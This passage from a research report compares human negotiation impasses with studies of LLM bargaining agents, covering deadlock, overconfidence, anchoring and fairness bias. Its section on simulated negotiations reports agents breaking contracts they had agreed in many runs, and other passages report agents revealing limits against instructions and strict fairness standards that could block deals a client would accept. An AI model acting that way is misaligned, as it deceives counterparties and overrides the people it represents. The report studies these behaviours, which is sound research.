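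A single statewide cap will be below some claims and above others. These results suggest it could help the most serious cases settle while making smaller ones harder to settle. No field study described here tests that prediction, and the players were students bargaining for grades in the first study and small sums in the second.

*Playing against an Apparent Opponent* (Landeo, Nikitin and Izmalkov, 2012) uses a mathematical model to show how a cap on damages could increase disputes among biased litigants. This can happen if the plaintiff considers the cap high and the defendant considers it low, so that each one's expectations shift further in their own favor. In the model, caps can also make potential defendants less careful, which would lead to more accidents and therefore more claims. A cap also reduces what the most badly injured people receive, so raising the settlement rate does not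 by itself make it a good policy.

### Changing who pays for a trial

Under the English rule, the loser pays both sides' legal costs. This can discourage settlement when both sides are optimistic, because each expects the other to pay. People often expect the rule to encourage settlement because it makes losing more expensive.

In the first section's lawsuit, each side pays its own $10,000 in costs. If the plaintiff thinks she has a 70% chance of winning and the defendant thinks she has a 50% chance, they can settle only at $60,000. If the loser pays both sides' costs, the plaintiff expects a 70% chance of gaining $100,000 and a 30% chance of losing $20,000, so a trial is worth $64,000 to her on average. The defendant expects a 50% chance of paying $120,000, or $60,000 on average, so no settlement is acceptable to both. In general, the largest disagreement about the plaintiff's chance of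 winning that still permits a settlement falls from 20 percentage points to just under 17.

In the laboratory lawsuits, McCabe and Inglis found that neither the English rule nor California's penalty for refusing a reasonable formal offer had a significant effect on settlement. Based on the arithmetic, the English rule's effect may be too small to detect. But the calculation assumes that neither side minds risk, and people who fear a large bill might settle more readily than it implies.

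Two other changes did increase settlement. One was making a trial more expensive, as the settlement condition predicts. If each side's costs rose from $10,000 to $20,000, the parties could disagree by up to 40 points and still settle. But the trials that still took place would waste more money, and the side that could better afford a trial would have an advantage. A court that raised its fees to encourage settlement might therefore make outcomes less just.

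The other was giving both sides more information about the case. Information that helps both sides predict the court's decision should bring them closer together, unlike the information about prizes that made impasses more common in Roth and Murnighan's experiment.

McCabe and Inglis also varied who paid the lawyer's costs. Lawyers who did not bear the cost of going to court settled less often. When they did settle, their tougher bargaining won larger sums, but their clients were worse off on balance. A rule that changes the parties' incentives may therefore achieve little if the lawyers who bargain for them are paid in a different way.

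### How the remedies compare

| Remedy | Cause it targets | Best evidence | Size of effect | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listing weaknesses in one's own case | Self-serving forecasts | Babcock and colleagues, 49 student pairs | Failures to settle fell from 35% to 4% | Similar exercise did not improve practising lawyers' forecasts |
| Warnings and appeals to be neutral | Self-serving forecasts | Landeo; Spamann, 391 law students | No detectable effect | Jeklic reduced bias using methods that included a warning |
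| Independent outcome predictions | Overconfidence | Sadka and colleagues, live cases in Mexico City | Same-day settlements rose by 4 to 5 points | Worked only when the worker was present |
| Mediation | Bluffing, distrust and poor forecasts | Randomised trials in Charlottesville and California | More and faster custody agreements; 24–30% fewer civil trials | RAND found no clear savings in time or cost |
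| Conventional arbitration | The cost of an impasse, not its cause | Ashenfelter and colleagues' 1992 experiment | More disputes than when failure cost the whole sum | Real strikes rarely cost the parties everything |
| Final-offer arbitration | Reluctance to make concessions | The same experiment | At least as many disputes as conventional arbitration | Players knew the odds better than real parties do |
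| Hired experts | Self-serving bias | Ashenfelter and Dahl, 18 years of New Jersey cases | Signs of less bias early on, with no clear figure for settlements | Experts later served mainly to persuade arbitrators |
| Damage caps | Disagreement about the award | Babcock and Pogarsky's experiments | More settlements with a low cap, fewer with a high one | Caps also reduce compensation |
| Loser pays | Disregard of the cost of a trial | McCabe and Inglis, laboratory lawsuits | No significant effect | Can remove the settlement range when both sides are optimistic |
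| More information about the case | Private information and mutual optimism | McCabe and Inglis | More settlements | Some information creates new arguments about fairness |

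## How often do AI negotiators fail to agree, and how do they fail?

Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents for part of their bargaining, according to MIT Sloan (2026). The agents that researchers study most run on large language models, AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text and can hold a conversation.

Researchers can set up such a negotiator with little more than written instructions. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), for example, a model plays a buyer interested in a 2019 Honda Civic listed for $15,000. The buyer and seller each get private instructions and then exchange messages. The buyer is told that it would like to pay about $10,500 and that it earns nothing if the turns run out before the two sides agree. Many experiments also give each side an exact reservation value.

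### Failure rates when a deal was possible

In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 13 models each bargained over a price 1,800 times against a computer program, so every model faced the same behaviour. Two-thirds of the negotiations had a settlement range. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), each of nine models negotiated a supply contract with a copy of itself. Only the buyer knew whether demand for the product would be high or low, and the two sides had ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment.

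*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) matched 13 models against each other in business-school cases, including a job offer with several terms. *Protocol Compression Changes Which Party Pays* (Lee, 2026) had small, cheap models negotiate a purchase with five terms and 1,440 possible contracts. The table leaves out negotiations that had no settlement range. The models' developers include OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Alibaba (Qwen), xAI (Grok) and Baidu (ERNIE).

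| Study | Models | Opponent | Ended without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Computer program | 0.1–4.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Computer program | 47.8% |
| Liang and Xu | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max | Same model | 0% |
| Liang and Xu | GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen2.5-14B | Same model | 3.2% |
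| Zhu and colleagues | 13 models, from Grok 4.1 Fast (best) to ERNIE 4.5 (worst) | Each other | 3.5–21.1% |
| Lee | GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash | Each other | 50.6% |

The strongest recent models nearly always reach a deal when one is possible. People failed 10–20% of the time in the laboratory games described earlier, but the games were different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The task and the opponent affect the failure rate as much as the model does. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, failed to reach agreement in almost half of its negotiations with Zhang and colleagues' program but in fewer than one in ten with a copy of itself. The failure rate in Lee's study was probably high partly because there were many terms to negotiate and the models' reasoning, the working-out a model can do before it answers, was switched off.

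Some negotiations recorded as failures ended in agreement. *PieArena* counts a negotiation as having no deal if the two sides don't record their agreement in the required format. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) describes a check of 30 negotiations by Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. The scoring software had marked three as failures, but the agents had agreed in two of them. One agent had accepted the split without using the word "ACCEPT", which the software searched for. Screening models beforehand, however, lowers the recorded failure rate. Zhu and colleagues began with 326 models and dropped those that couldn't complete a trial negotiation.

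A high agreement rate also takes little skill. Zhang and colleagues tried a simple rule that gave up 30% of the remaining distance to its limit with each new offer. It reached a deal 99.9% of the time but captured only 39% of the available gains, compared with 69% for Claude Opus 4.6.

### People and models on the same task

In *PieArena*, business students at the end of a negotiation course tried to sell a property to GPT-5 in one case and negotiated a job offer with seven terms in the other. Seven of the 89 property negotiations and four of the 55 job negotiations ended without a deal. GPT-5 took 60% of the gains on the property. The students took 54% in the job case, even though they had just been coached on that kind of negotiation, and the difference from an even split could easily be chance. The students did not play these two cases against each other, so the experiment can't show whether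 two people would have failed to agree more often.

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, then had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both released in 2024, play the same games. A blue chip might be worth $0.20 to one player and $0.90 to another, so trading it could benefit both, but players saw only their own values. They took turns proposing a trade, nine proposals in all, and the other two accepted or refused. Players could not talk to each other.

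With three colours of chip, people captured 59% of the possible gains and GPT-4o captured 62%. People tended to ask for about as many chips as they offered, and the other players often refused. The models made cautious offers, sometimes giving up to five chips for each one they requested, and other copies of the model usually accepted. Many of these trades earned the proposer little or nothing, and giving chips away early left fewer for better trades later.

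Fewer refusals did not mean better bargaining. Qian and colleagues also wrote a conventional program that estimated the other players' values and proposed the trade with the largest estimated gain for itself. Other players often refused these trades, yet groups of these programs captured 74–80% of the possible gains. A refusal in this game uses up only one of nine turns, whereas refusing a final offer ends the talks.

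*AI exhibits human-like bargaining behaviour* (Kirshner, Pan and colleagues, 2026) also found that models were more willing than people to close a deal. The models played suppliers and retailers, and otherwise bargained much as people do.

### Deadlock and delay

When two AI agents deadlock even though both would prefer some available deal to no deal, the impasse is inefficient, as it would be between people. *Sharing the Road* (2026) shows how a deadlock can develop in simulated traffic, where agents for driverless and human-driven vehicles each claim a share of the road. In one negotiation, their combined claims fell from 110% of what was available to 105% and then to 100%, which gave them a deal in the third round. In another, both agents kept justifying their positions and their claims never became compatible.

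*Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026) reports 330 failures in 1,080 such trials. Agents generally agreed more often when their goal was fairness than when both were instructed to be aggressive. Hostile exchanges escalated in every failed trial but in only 2.7% of the successful ones. After one agent pushed, the other was more likely to lower its claim in successful talks and to raise it in failed ones. Part of this pattern is inevitable, because agents can't reach agreement while both keep raising their claims.

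The instructions a person writes for an AI negotiator can lead to deadlock. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a competition in which people wrote prompts for agents that then bargained with each other. Walsh reports for the MIT Sloan School of Management that aggressive agents sometimes won good terms but were more likely to reach an impasse. An aggressive prompt may still do better on average if the good terms make up for the lost deals.

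Agents can also agree on procedure and still fail to make a deal. Lee let some pairs invent a shorthand to save on the cost of long messages. They agreed on a shorthand in 121 of 135 negotiations, but only 9 of those 121 ended in a contract. Where a settlement range existed, the failure rate was 78%, compared with 51% for pairs negotiating in plain English.

Costly delay also counts as impasse. Liang and Xu's models took 2.98 rounds on average, while ideal bargaining would take 1.25. Much of the difference came from sellers' opening offers. A seller who can't tell whether the buyer needs about 80 units or about 40 should start with an offer aimed at the high-demand buyer. That buyer accepts at once, while a low-demand buyer makes a counteroffer and the two agree in the second round. The models instead opened at around 60 units, which suits neither type of buyer.

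If each round reduces the value of a deal by 10%, the models lost 25% of the possible gains, compared with 2.5% under ideal bargaining. But the prompt set that 10% loss, and a real round between two models takes seconds. Delay would matter more if a manager had to approve every offer. The extra rounds also had some benefit. The strongest models took the longest, 3.25 rounds against 2.75 for the weakest, and their contracts captured 98.9% of the possible gains before losses from delay, against 91.0% for the weakest.

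### Deals that should not have happened

Instead of reaching an impasse, a negotiator can fail by accepting a deal worse than its reservation value, which leaves it worse off than walking away. Liang and Xu told every model to refuse contracts that lost money, but among the three weakest models, 19.2% of negotiations still ended in a contract that lost money for one side. The rate was 36.2% for GPT-4o-mini, 20.0% for Qwen2.5-14B and 2.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only one of the three that can reason before answering. It was zero for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max.

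Most of these mistakes were arithmetic errors by buyers. Suppose a buyer can expect to sell about 40 units at $60 each. Paying $2,500 for 50 units looks reasonable at $50 a unit, but the buyer will take in less than $2,400 on average. Software that checks each offer against the limit before the agent can accept would catch such errors, and Liang and Xu recommend it for weaker models.

A low no-deal rate can hide deals that some agents should have refused. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), five agents negotiated a project while one of them secretly tried to prevent any deal. A proposal needed four of the five votes. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4-Mini reached agreement in 99.5% of games, but in about two-thirds of them some agent accepted less than its own minimum. With reasoning, it reached agreement in 95.5% of games, and the share of games ending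 in a deal that met every agent's minimum rose from about 32% to about 81%. Grok 4.1 Fast reached agreement in 66.5% of games without reasoning and 41.5% with it, but with reasoning no agent accepted less than its minimum.

Models can also recognise when no deal would benefit both sides. A third of Zhang and colleagues' negotiations had no settlement range. In those, only one of the 13 models, Qwen3.6-Plus, struck a deal, and it did so once in 600 attempts.

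It isn't always clear whether a price is a limit. *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone and whose agent agreed to pay $900. If $500 was the most the buyer would pay, the agent should not have made the deal. If it was only a hope, like the $10,500 for the Honda, the agent may just have bargained badly.

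### Giving too much away

An agent can stay within its limits and still do badly. Two common mistakes are revealing the limit and conceding too fast. Both make an impasse less likely. For example, a buyer who knows that the seller would take $225,000 also knows that a deal is possible.

*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people in the sale of a house. The asking price was $240,000, the seller would accept $225,000 and the buyer would pay $235,000. Each model negotiated against a copy of itself 100 times.

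| Negotiators | Median price |
|---|---|
| People | $230,000 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 |

People split the $10,000 evenly, while two of the models left the seller with nothing. Sellers running on GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini often disclosed their limit early, against instructions. The models also adapted poorly when Shah and colleagues changed each side's bargaining power. In four of six scenarios, GPT-4.1-nano settled at $235,000, the most the buyer would pay, whichever side had the advantage. All four models are small and date from 2024 and 2025, so the results may not hold for current ones.

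Larger models can also concede too fast. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had Qwen3-235B negotiate the sale of a car with ten terms, such as price, delivery date and warranty. In some runs, they told the seller what the buyer cared about most. A good negotiator would use this to trade, for example by offering a longer warranty for a higher price. The model's written reasoning showed that it understood the buyer's priorities, but it tended to give the buyer what they wanted without asking for enough in return. The informed seller ended up worse off than an uninformed one, and the buyer ended up better off. Requiring the agents to name something they wanted in exchange before each offer did not make the final agreements more efficient.

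Zhang and colleagues found a related weakness in all 13 models. Their program sometimes sent messages that gave accurate clues about how tough it would be. The models earned less with these clues than with uninformative messages. Friendly messages led them to concede too much.

To find out why models fell short of the best possible play, Zhang and colleagues told some of them the opponent's limit, urgency and attitude. This closed the whole gap for Claude Opus 4.7, so its problem was acting under uncertainty. The same information barely helped GPT-4o-mini, which couldn't use it.

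### What simulated negotiations leave out

Most experiments stop once the agents agree. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) also had agents carry out the catering contracts they had negotiated. When prices and deliveries were very unpredictable, the agents often agreed on contracts that did not benefit both sides. In one such setting, only 3 of 9 pairings of models negotiated contracts that did. The agents also broke their contracts in 16–90% of runs, depending on the conditions, often when keeping to the terms would have been easy. Instructions or penalties aimed at cheating cut this to 2.8–13.1%. In *TradeWar* (2026), which simulates trade talks between countries, some friendly verbal agreements never became valid terms on tariffs or exports. An experiment that only counts agreements would record the failures in both studies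 as successes.

Simulated agents usually receive their goals as exact numbers. A real user may not have worked out a reservation value, or may care about things that don't convert into points, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. In one version of the Honda experiment, the agent doesn't know the buyer's limits and has to ask, which is closer to how a person would use an agent.

Many experiments also pair a model with a copy of itself, but two companies may well use different models. Mixing models seems to have little effect on whether the strongest ones agree. Liang and Xu ran 1,440 negotiations between GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max, and all ended in a deal. It had more effect on how the gains were split, and Qwen3-Max kept only 27% of them when selling to the other two.

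AI agents have started to bargain with one another over real goods, but on a small scale compared with these simulations. Liang and Xu describe Project Deal, in which Anthropic's employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for them, with no person involved in the bargaining. More capable agents sold for higher prices and bought for lower ones. Walmart's agents negotiate smaller contracts with thousands of suppliers. No-deal rates from such systems would show how often agents fail to agree when money is at stake, but, as with eBay's records, not how many of those failures were inefficient.

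## Which human causes of impasse appear in AI systems?

Some causes of impasse, such as private information, don't depend on human weakness. If a seller's agent knows the lowest price its client would take and the buyer's agent doesn't, both have the same reason to bluff that two people would. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem about private information therefore applies to software as well as people.

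It is harder to predict which psychological causes will carry over. Language models learn from text by people who were often overconfident, angry or sure they were being fair, but that doesn't show which of these tendencies will appear when a model bargains. Researchers have tested some of them directly and others only in tasks that resemble bargaining, and a few seem untested.

### Overconfidence

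The most direct evidence comes from debates. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025), ten models, including o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, argued about six policy questions in 60 debates. Each side wrote an opening speech, a rebuttal and a final speech. After each speech, the model privately rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100. Only one side can win, so the two ratings should add up to about 100.

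The models' average estimate of their chance of winning was 72.9% before they saw any of the other side's case and 83.3% at the end. The average should have been 50% throughout, with opposing arguments lowering some estimates and raising others. College debaters in an earlier study put their chances at about 65%, but their estimates varied far more than the models' did.

Part of the overconfidence might have come from expecting a weaker opponent. Prasad and Nguyen therefore had each model debate a copy of itself and told it that the opponent was equally capable. Confidence still rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. When told that the odds were exactly 50%, the models opened at 50.0% on average and rose to 57.1%.

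The paper reports that 61.7% of the 60 debates between different models ended with both sides above 75%. It gives the same figure for the share of all 240 debates, including those between copies, that ended with both sides above 50%. The above-75% figure agrees with the paper's other results, since the shares for the four sets of debates (61.7%, 35.0%, 0% and 33.3%) average to the 32.5% given for all 240. The above-50% figure may match by coincidence or be a copying error.

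Suppose two agents had this much confidence in the first section's $100,000 lawsuit. The parties can settle that case if their estimates of the plaintiff's chances differ by no more than 20 percentage points. They reach that limit when each side puts its own chance of winning at 60%, because the defendant then puts the plaintiff's chance at 40%. If their average confidence is any higher, there is no settlement range.

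| Debate | Opening confidence | Gap between the two sides | Closing confidence | Gap between the two sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 46 points | 83.3% | 67 points |
| Copies of one model | 64.1% | 28 points | 75.2% | 50 points |
| Copies, each side's number visible to the other | 63.5% | 27 points | 74.2% | 48 points |
| Copies, with the odds given as 50% | 50.0% | 0 points | 57.1% | 14 points |

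If each agent were 72.9% confident of winning, the plaintiff's agent would refuse anything below $62,900 and the defendant's agent would pay at most $37,100. Arguing the case would push them further apart, to $73,300 and $26,700 by the end of the debate. The models' opening estimates add up to 146%, close to the 147% total for workers and firms' lawyers in the first phase of the Mexico City experiment.

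Prasad and Nguyen also tried a prompt that asked each model to consider why its opponent might win, much like the exercise in which students listed the weaknesses in their own case. Confidence still rose, but only from 67.0% to 70.1%. Two agents who were each 70.1% confident of winning would disagree about the odds by 40 points. Only a prompt that stated the true odds brought average confidence within the range where this lawsuit could settle.

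*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested whether models act on forecasts of their own success. Models could accept or decline each of nine programming contracts in a series, which paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The tasks were chosen so that a model could solve about half of them. Every model overestimated its chances, but accepted or declined contracts in a way that made sense given its estimates. An overconfident agent would therefore probably refuse settlements that an accurate one would accept. However, some models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, accepted far fewer contracts after several failures, although their stated confidence fell only a little. Such caution about risk would make an agent readier to settle and might offset some of its overconfidence.

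Nobody seems to have repeated the debates with the newest models, but newer models are overconfident about their own programming. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely finished code was to solve the problem.

| Model | Average estimate of success | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
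| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

When the prompt asked the models to look for bugs first, the share of failed attempts that they rated at 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%. GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence fell by about the same amount for good code as for bad, so the prompt lowered its estimates without helping it tell the two apart.

Criticism doesn't seem to help either. *CRAwDAD* (2025) reports that models did not become less confident in an answer after defending it against an opponent. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), agents' confidence in the second round of a debate correlated at 0.69 with their confidence in the first round and only 0.10 with whether they were right.

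AI forecasts could make settlement easier when models make the same errors, since two sides can settle on a wrong forecast if they share it. Before attempting the programming tasks, Kaddour and colleagues' three models agreed 87% of the time on whether a task would succeed, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. If opposing lawyers asked similar models for a neutral forecast, they might get the same wrong answer and settle on it. The debates suggest that this advantage shrinks once each model has a side to argue.

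### Anchoring

Anchoring means letting the first number mentioned pull later judgments towards it. Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, found it in models such as GPT-4, and it persists in stronger ones. Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, had models bargain with copies of themselves over an item that the seller valued at 20 to 40 and the buyer at 60 to 80. They measured how far the seller's first offer and the final price were along the settlement range. The rank correlation between the two was 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where 1 would mean that the final prices ranked in exactly the same order as the first offers.

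These correlations probably overstate the effect. Suppose every seller opened at 50 and every pair settled at 48. The two prices would lie 75% and 70% of the way along the range if the limits were 20 and 60, but 25% and 20% of the way if the limits were 40 and 80. The correlation would be perfect even though the first offer never varied. Sellers in the experiment did tend to open at 50 or another multiple of five, whatever the item was worth to them. A buyer may also learn something about the seller's costs from a first offer, so it isn't always a mistake to consider it. Setting the first offer at random would separate these explanations.

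In Cosentino and colleagues' car negotiations, the final terms also depended much more on the first price proposed than on what the two agents valued. Anchoring like this mostly changes who gains from a deal, but it can cause an impasse if the first price is outside the settlement range. If a seller who would accept 30 opens at 90 and the talks stay close to 90, a buyer who would pay up to 70 will leave.

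In the human experiment with a high cap on damages, an irrelevant number moved each side's forecast in its own favour. Researchers could test whether the same number widens the gap between the forecasts of two models, one representing the plaintiff and the other the defendant.

### Biased judgments of fairness

*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared how models and 150 people judged their own share in the same divisions of pirate treasure. Each treasure had ten items to divide among four pirates, who valued each item differently. People accepted their share 73% of the time, compared with only 30% for GPT-5.6-Terra and 28% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Phi-4, a small model, came closer to people at 63%.

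Most models readily accepted a share only if they valued no other pirate's share more. Ten indivisible items often can't be divided in a way that meets this standard. For example, a pirate might value its own share at 30% of the treasure, more than an equal quarter, but value another pirate's share at 35%. Han and colleagues warn that an agent with such a strict standard could block agreements its client would have accepted.

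A strict standard isn't necessarily self-serving, and because the models judged only their own shares, the experiment can't show whether they would have demanded as much for someone else. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) gave models the roles of different players in the same division problem. Some answers favoured the model's own player, while others sacrificed its interests. In the original experiment with people, having a stake in the division made no significant difference, so this problem may be a poor test of self-serving bias.

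*Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer, 2025) is the closest match to the motorcycle accident experiments. In the study, o1 and Llama 3.3 summarised 200 Swiss court decisions in the role of a judge, a prosecutor or a lawyer for one side. Another model scored o1's summaries from 0 to 10 for bias, based on what they left out compared with an expert's summary. The summaries o1 wrote as a lawyer scored about half a point higher than those it wrote as a judge, and the ones it wrote as a prosecutor scored only 0.15 higher.

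Some of this bias came from the lawyers following their prompts, which asked for arguments that supported their client. A human lawyer can also write a one-sided summary without believing it. The bias matters for settlement if it changes what the lawyer expects a court to do, and a summary doesn't show whether it does.

Models seem less biased than people when they have no assigned role. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) repeated four studies of political reasoning on ten models and did not find the human pattern. This suggests the bias is more likely to come from being assigned a side than from training on human text alone, though results on political reasoning may not carry over to lawsuits.

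Nobody seems to have run the accident experiment on language models, though it would be easy to do. Researchers could tell some models their side before they read the case file and others only afterwards. The same model could take both roles thousands of times without remembering the case, which no person could do. The researchers would need a new case, because the original is probably discussed in the models' training data. They should also ask each model what a neutral judge would decide, to check whether its forecast has shifted or it is only arguing for its client.

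### Credit, blame and give-and-take

Some tests of "self-serving bias" in models, such as the one in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), measure whether a model takes credit for success and blames failure on circumstances. That tendency could matter in a dispute over who caused a loss, but it is different from judging fairness in one's own favour.

Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, found a weak self-serving bias in pairs of Llama 3.3 agents. Each agent chose how far to venture towards a larger reward, with a greater risk of attack by a predator, and the midpoint of the two choices determined what both received. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agents claimed 0.031 more responsibility for successes than for failures, compared with 0.081 for people doing the same task.

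Both people and agents moved towards their partner's choices. People also tended to move closer when their partner had just moved closer, but the agents showed no detectable response of this kind. In a negotiation, such agents might be less likely to harden their position because the other side had refused to move, but also less likely to reward a concession. The experiment tested only one model, with instructions that set each agent's attitude to risk, so other models may behave differently.

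### Offers from an opponent

*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) comes closest to testing reactive devaluation, but it uses opinions instead of offers. Four models gave 192,000 ratings of how far they agreed with 4,800 statements on topics such as health care and the war in Ukraine, first without a source and then with various invented sources.

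The models agreed less with statements attributed to "a person from China". Agreement by DeepSeek's reasoning model fell by about 6 percentage points on average, and by 24 points on international politics. In one case, it rated its agreement with a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence at 85% when the statement came from "a person" and 0% when it came from a person from China, explaining that someone from China should support the Chinese government's position. This looks like a judgment about which views suit which people, not distrust of an opponent. Three of the four models also agreed less with statements that the prompt attributed to the model itself, the opposite of favouring one's own side.

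No published test seems to apply this method to a bargaining offer. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) cites the research on reactive devaluation, but its three measures of bargaining style are how aggressively an agent opens, how fast it concedes and how patient it is. None of these would show whether an agent values an offer less because of who made it.

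A direct test could use the design suggested earlier for people. An agent would get 50 points for no deal and 60 for accepting an offer chosen by the opponent, a mediator or a random draw. Repeating the test with vague terms would show how much reasonable suspicion adds.

### Shared interests and sacred values

Models seem good at spotting mutual gains when they can see what each side values. Han and colleagues let people and models swap shares and showed them what each swap was worth to both sides. Every model took a mutually beneficial swap more than 80% of the time, while people did so less than half the time. But some people also made swaps that helped another player at their own expense, which most models never did.

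Fixed-pie perception is an assumption people make before they know what the other side wants, so it needs a different test. The closest existing test is by Cosentino and colleagues, who gave both agents a ranked list of the other's priorities. This raised the agents' combined gains by only about 5%, so mistaken assumptions about those priorities were probably not the main obstacle to better deals. Researchers could measure the assumption directly by asking a model, before the first message, what it expects the other side to want, as they have long asked people.

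I found no study that tests whether a model refuses money for something sacred. A test could copy the design of the surveys in the West Bank and Gaza. A model would represent a family that refuses to sell its burial ground, and would receive the same proposal with nothing added, with a large payment, or with an apology. If the payment made the model less likely to accept, the model would be reproducing the human pattern. A model that only obeyed an instruction not to sell would refuse all three.

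### Anger by instruction

In *Deal Me Maybe*, Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026) assigned buyers and sellers one of five emotions, or none, in their prompts. Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, bargained with copies of themselves over 350 consumer products.

| Buyer's prompt | Ended in a deal | Buyer rejected the offer | Ran out of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 0.4% | 87.2% | 12.4% |
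| Neutral | 15.3% | 56.9% | 27.7% |
| Happy | 28.9% | 30.3% | 40.8% |

These deal rates are low partly because half of the negotiations had no settlement range. In that half, the buyer's budget was 20% below the seller's cost, while in the other half it was 20% above the retail price. Even if every deal came from the half with a settlement range, angry buyers reached a deal in less than 1% of those negotiations, compared with 31% for neutral buyers and 58% for happy ones.

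Sellers cut their prices about twice as fast for angry buyers as for neutral ones, yet the angry buyers still walked away. The prompt told angry agents to "respond firmly", which might explain some of the refusals, but a prompt that only named the emotion gave similar results.

The experiment assigned the models an emotion to act out, so it doesn't show that models become angry by themselves. It also can't show whether the agents refused in order to punish the seller, as most people who turn down money out of anger seem to do. The impunity game, in which a rejection loses only the responder's share, could test this. An agent that rejected offers as often there as in the ordinary ultimatum game would be copying how angry people talk and act, without their aim of punishing the other side.

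Models also respond to emotion in others. Bianchi and colleagues found that agents earned 20% more against GPT-4 when they pretended to be desperate.

### How a bias could reach a negotiating agent

An agent can pick up a bias from human text during pretraining, when it learns to predict what comes next. It can also pick one up in later training, when developers reward answers that people like or results that count as winning. Its client can also introduce a bias through the instructions and limits they give it.

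Researchers can separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training by testing the same model before and after the later stage. Prasad and Nguyen cite studies in which training on human preferences made overconfidence worse, which suggests that models are overconfident partly because people like confident answers. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied how models balance competing aims in polite speech. They found that the choice of pretrained model and its data had more lasting effects than the feedback or training method that developers used afterwards. Overconfidence and politeness may therefore have different origins.

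An AI agent trained to please people may concede too much, while one trained to win may hold out too long. Researchers could test this by training copies of one model, rewarding some for users' approval and others for the money they make, and comparing how often each group fails to reach a deal.

A client's influence is the easiest cause to isolate, because researchers can keep the model the same and change only the instructions. In the accident case, they could compare a neutral brief with one that a real plaintiff or defendant wrote. If the two sides' forecasts differed only under the clients' briefs, the clients would be the source of the difference. If they also differed under neutral briefs, researchers would need to look at the model's training.

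A biased client can cause an impasse even if the agent is unbiased, because an agent that obeys an overconfident plaintiff's minimum will refuse reasonable offers. The agent could prevent this only by telling the client before the talks begin that their estimate looks too high.

### Causes that depend on human lives

People's anger often fades with time, but an instruction written in anger stays in effect until someone changes it. A manager who writes an agent's prompt an hour after an insulting phone call may feel calmer the next day, while the agent goes on refusing offers. If the manager has to approve the deal, the anger can also return and lead the manager to reject terms the agent has already accepted.

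A company that negotiates through an AI model may have a reputation to protect, even though the model itself doesn't have one as a union leader does. If an agent bargains with thousands of suppliers and gives way whenever one threatens to leave, suppliers will learn to make the threat. The company may then have good reason to let some worthwhile deals fail, just as Hicks's union strikes occasionally to keep its threat believable. Suppliers may also be able to practise against the same model before the real talks, and habits such as opening at round numbers would make it easier to predict.

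Members and voters still affect a negotiation run by an AI agent, because their leaders limit what the agent may accept. If a union leader has promised members at least $2 an hour and sets that as the agent's minimum, the agent will refuse $1.90 even if the members would have taken it. The leader, unlike the agent, might lose their job for accepting less. Leaders might find it easier to accept a compromise if they could say that neutral software had proposed it, though I know of no evidence that members would accept that explanation.

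A lawyer's fee gives the lawyer interests that differ from the client's. An AI agent earns no fee, but the same conflict arises if whoever runs the agent earns money from the result. A software company that charges 2% of every contract signed earns nothing from an impasse, so it would gain even from a deal at the client's exact limit, where the client gains nothing. This would lead to too many deals rather than too few. A law firm that takes 30% of what its clients recover might instead set its agent to hold out for a trial when the client would be better off settling. An accurate forecast may do little good if it goes only to the lawyer, as in Mexico City.
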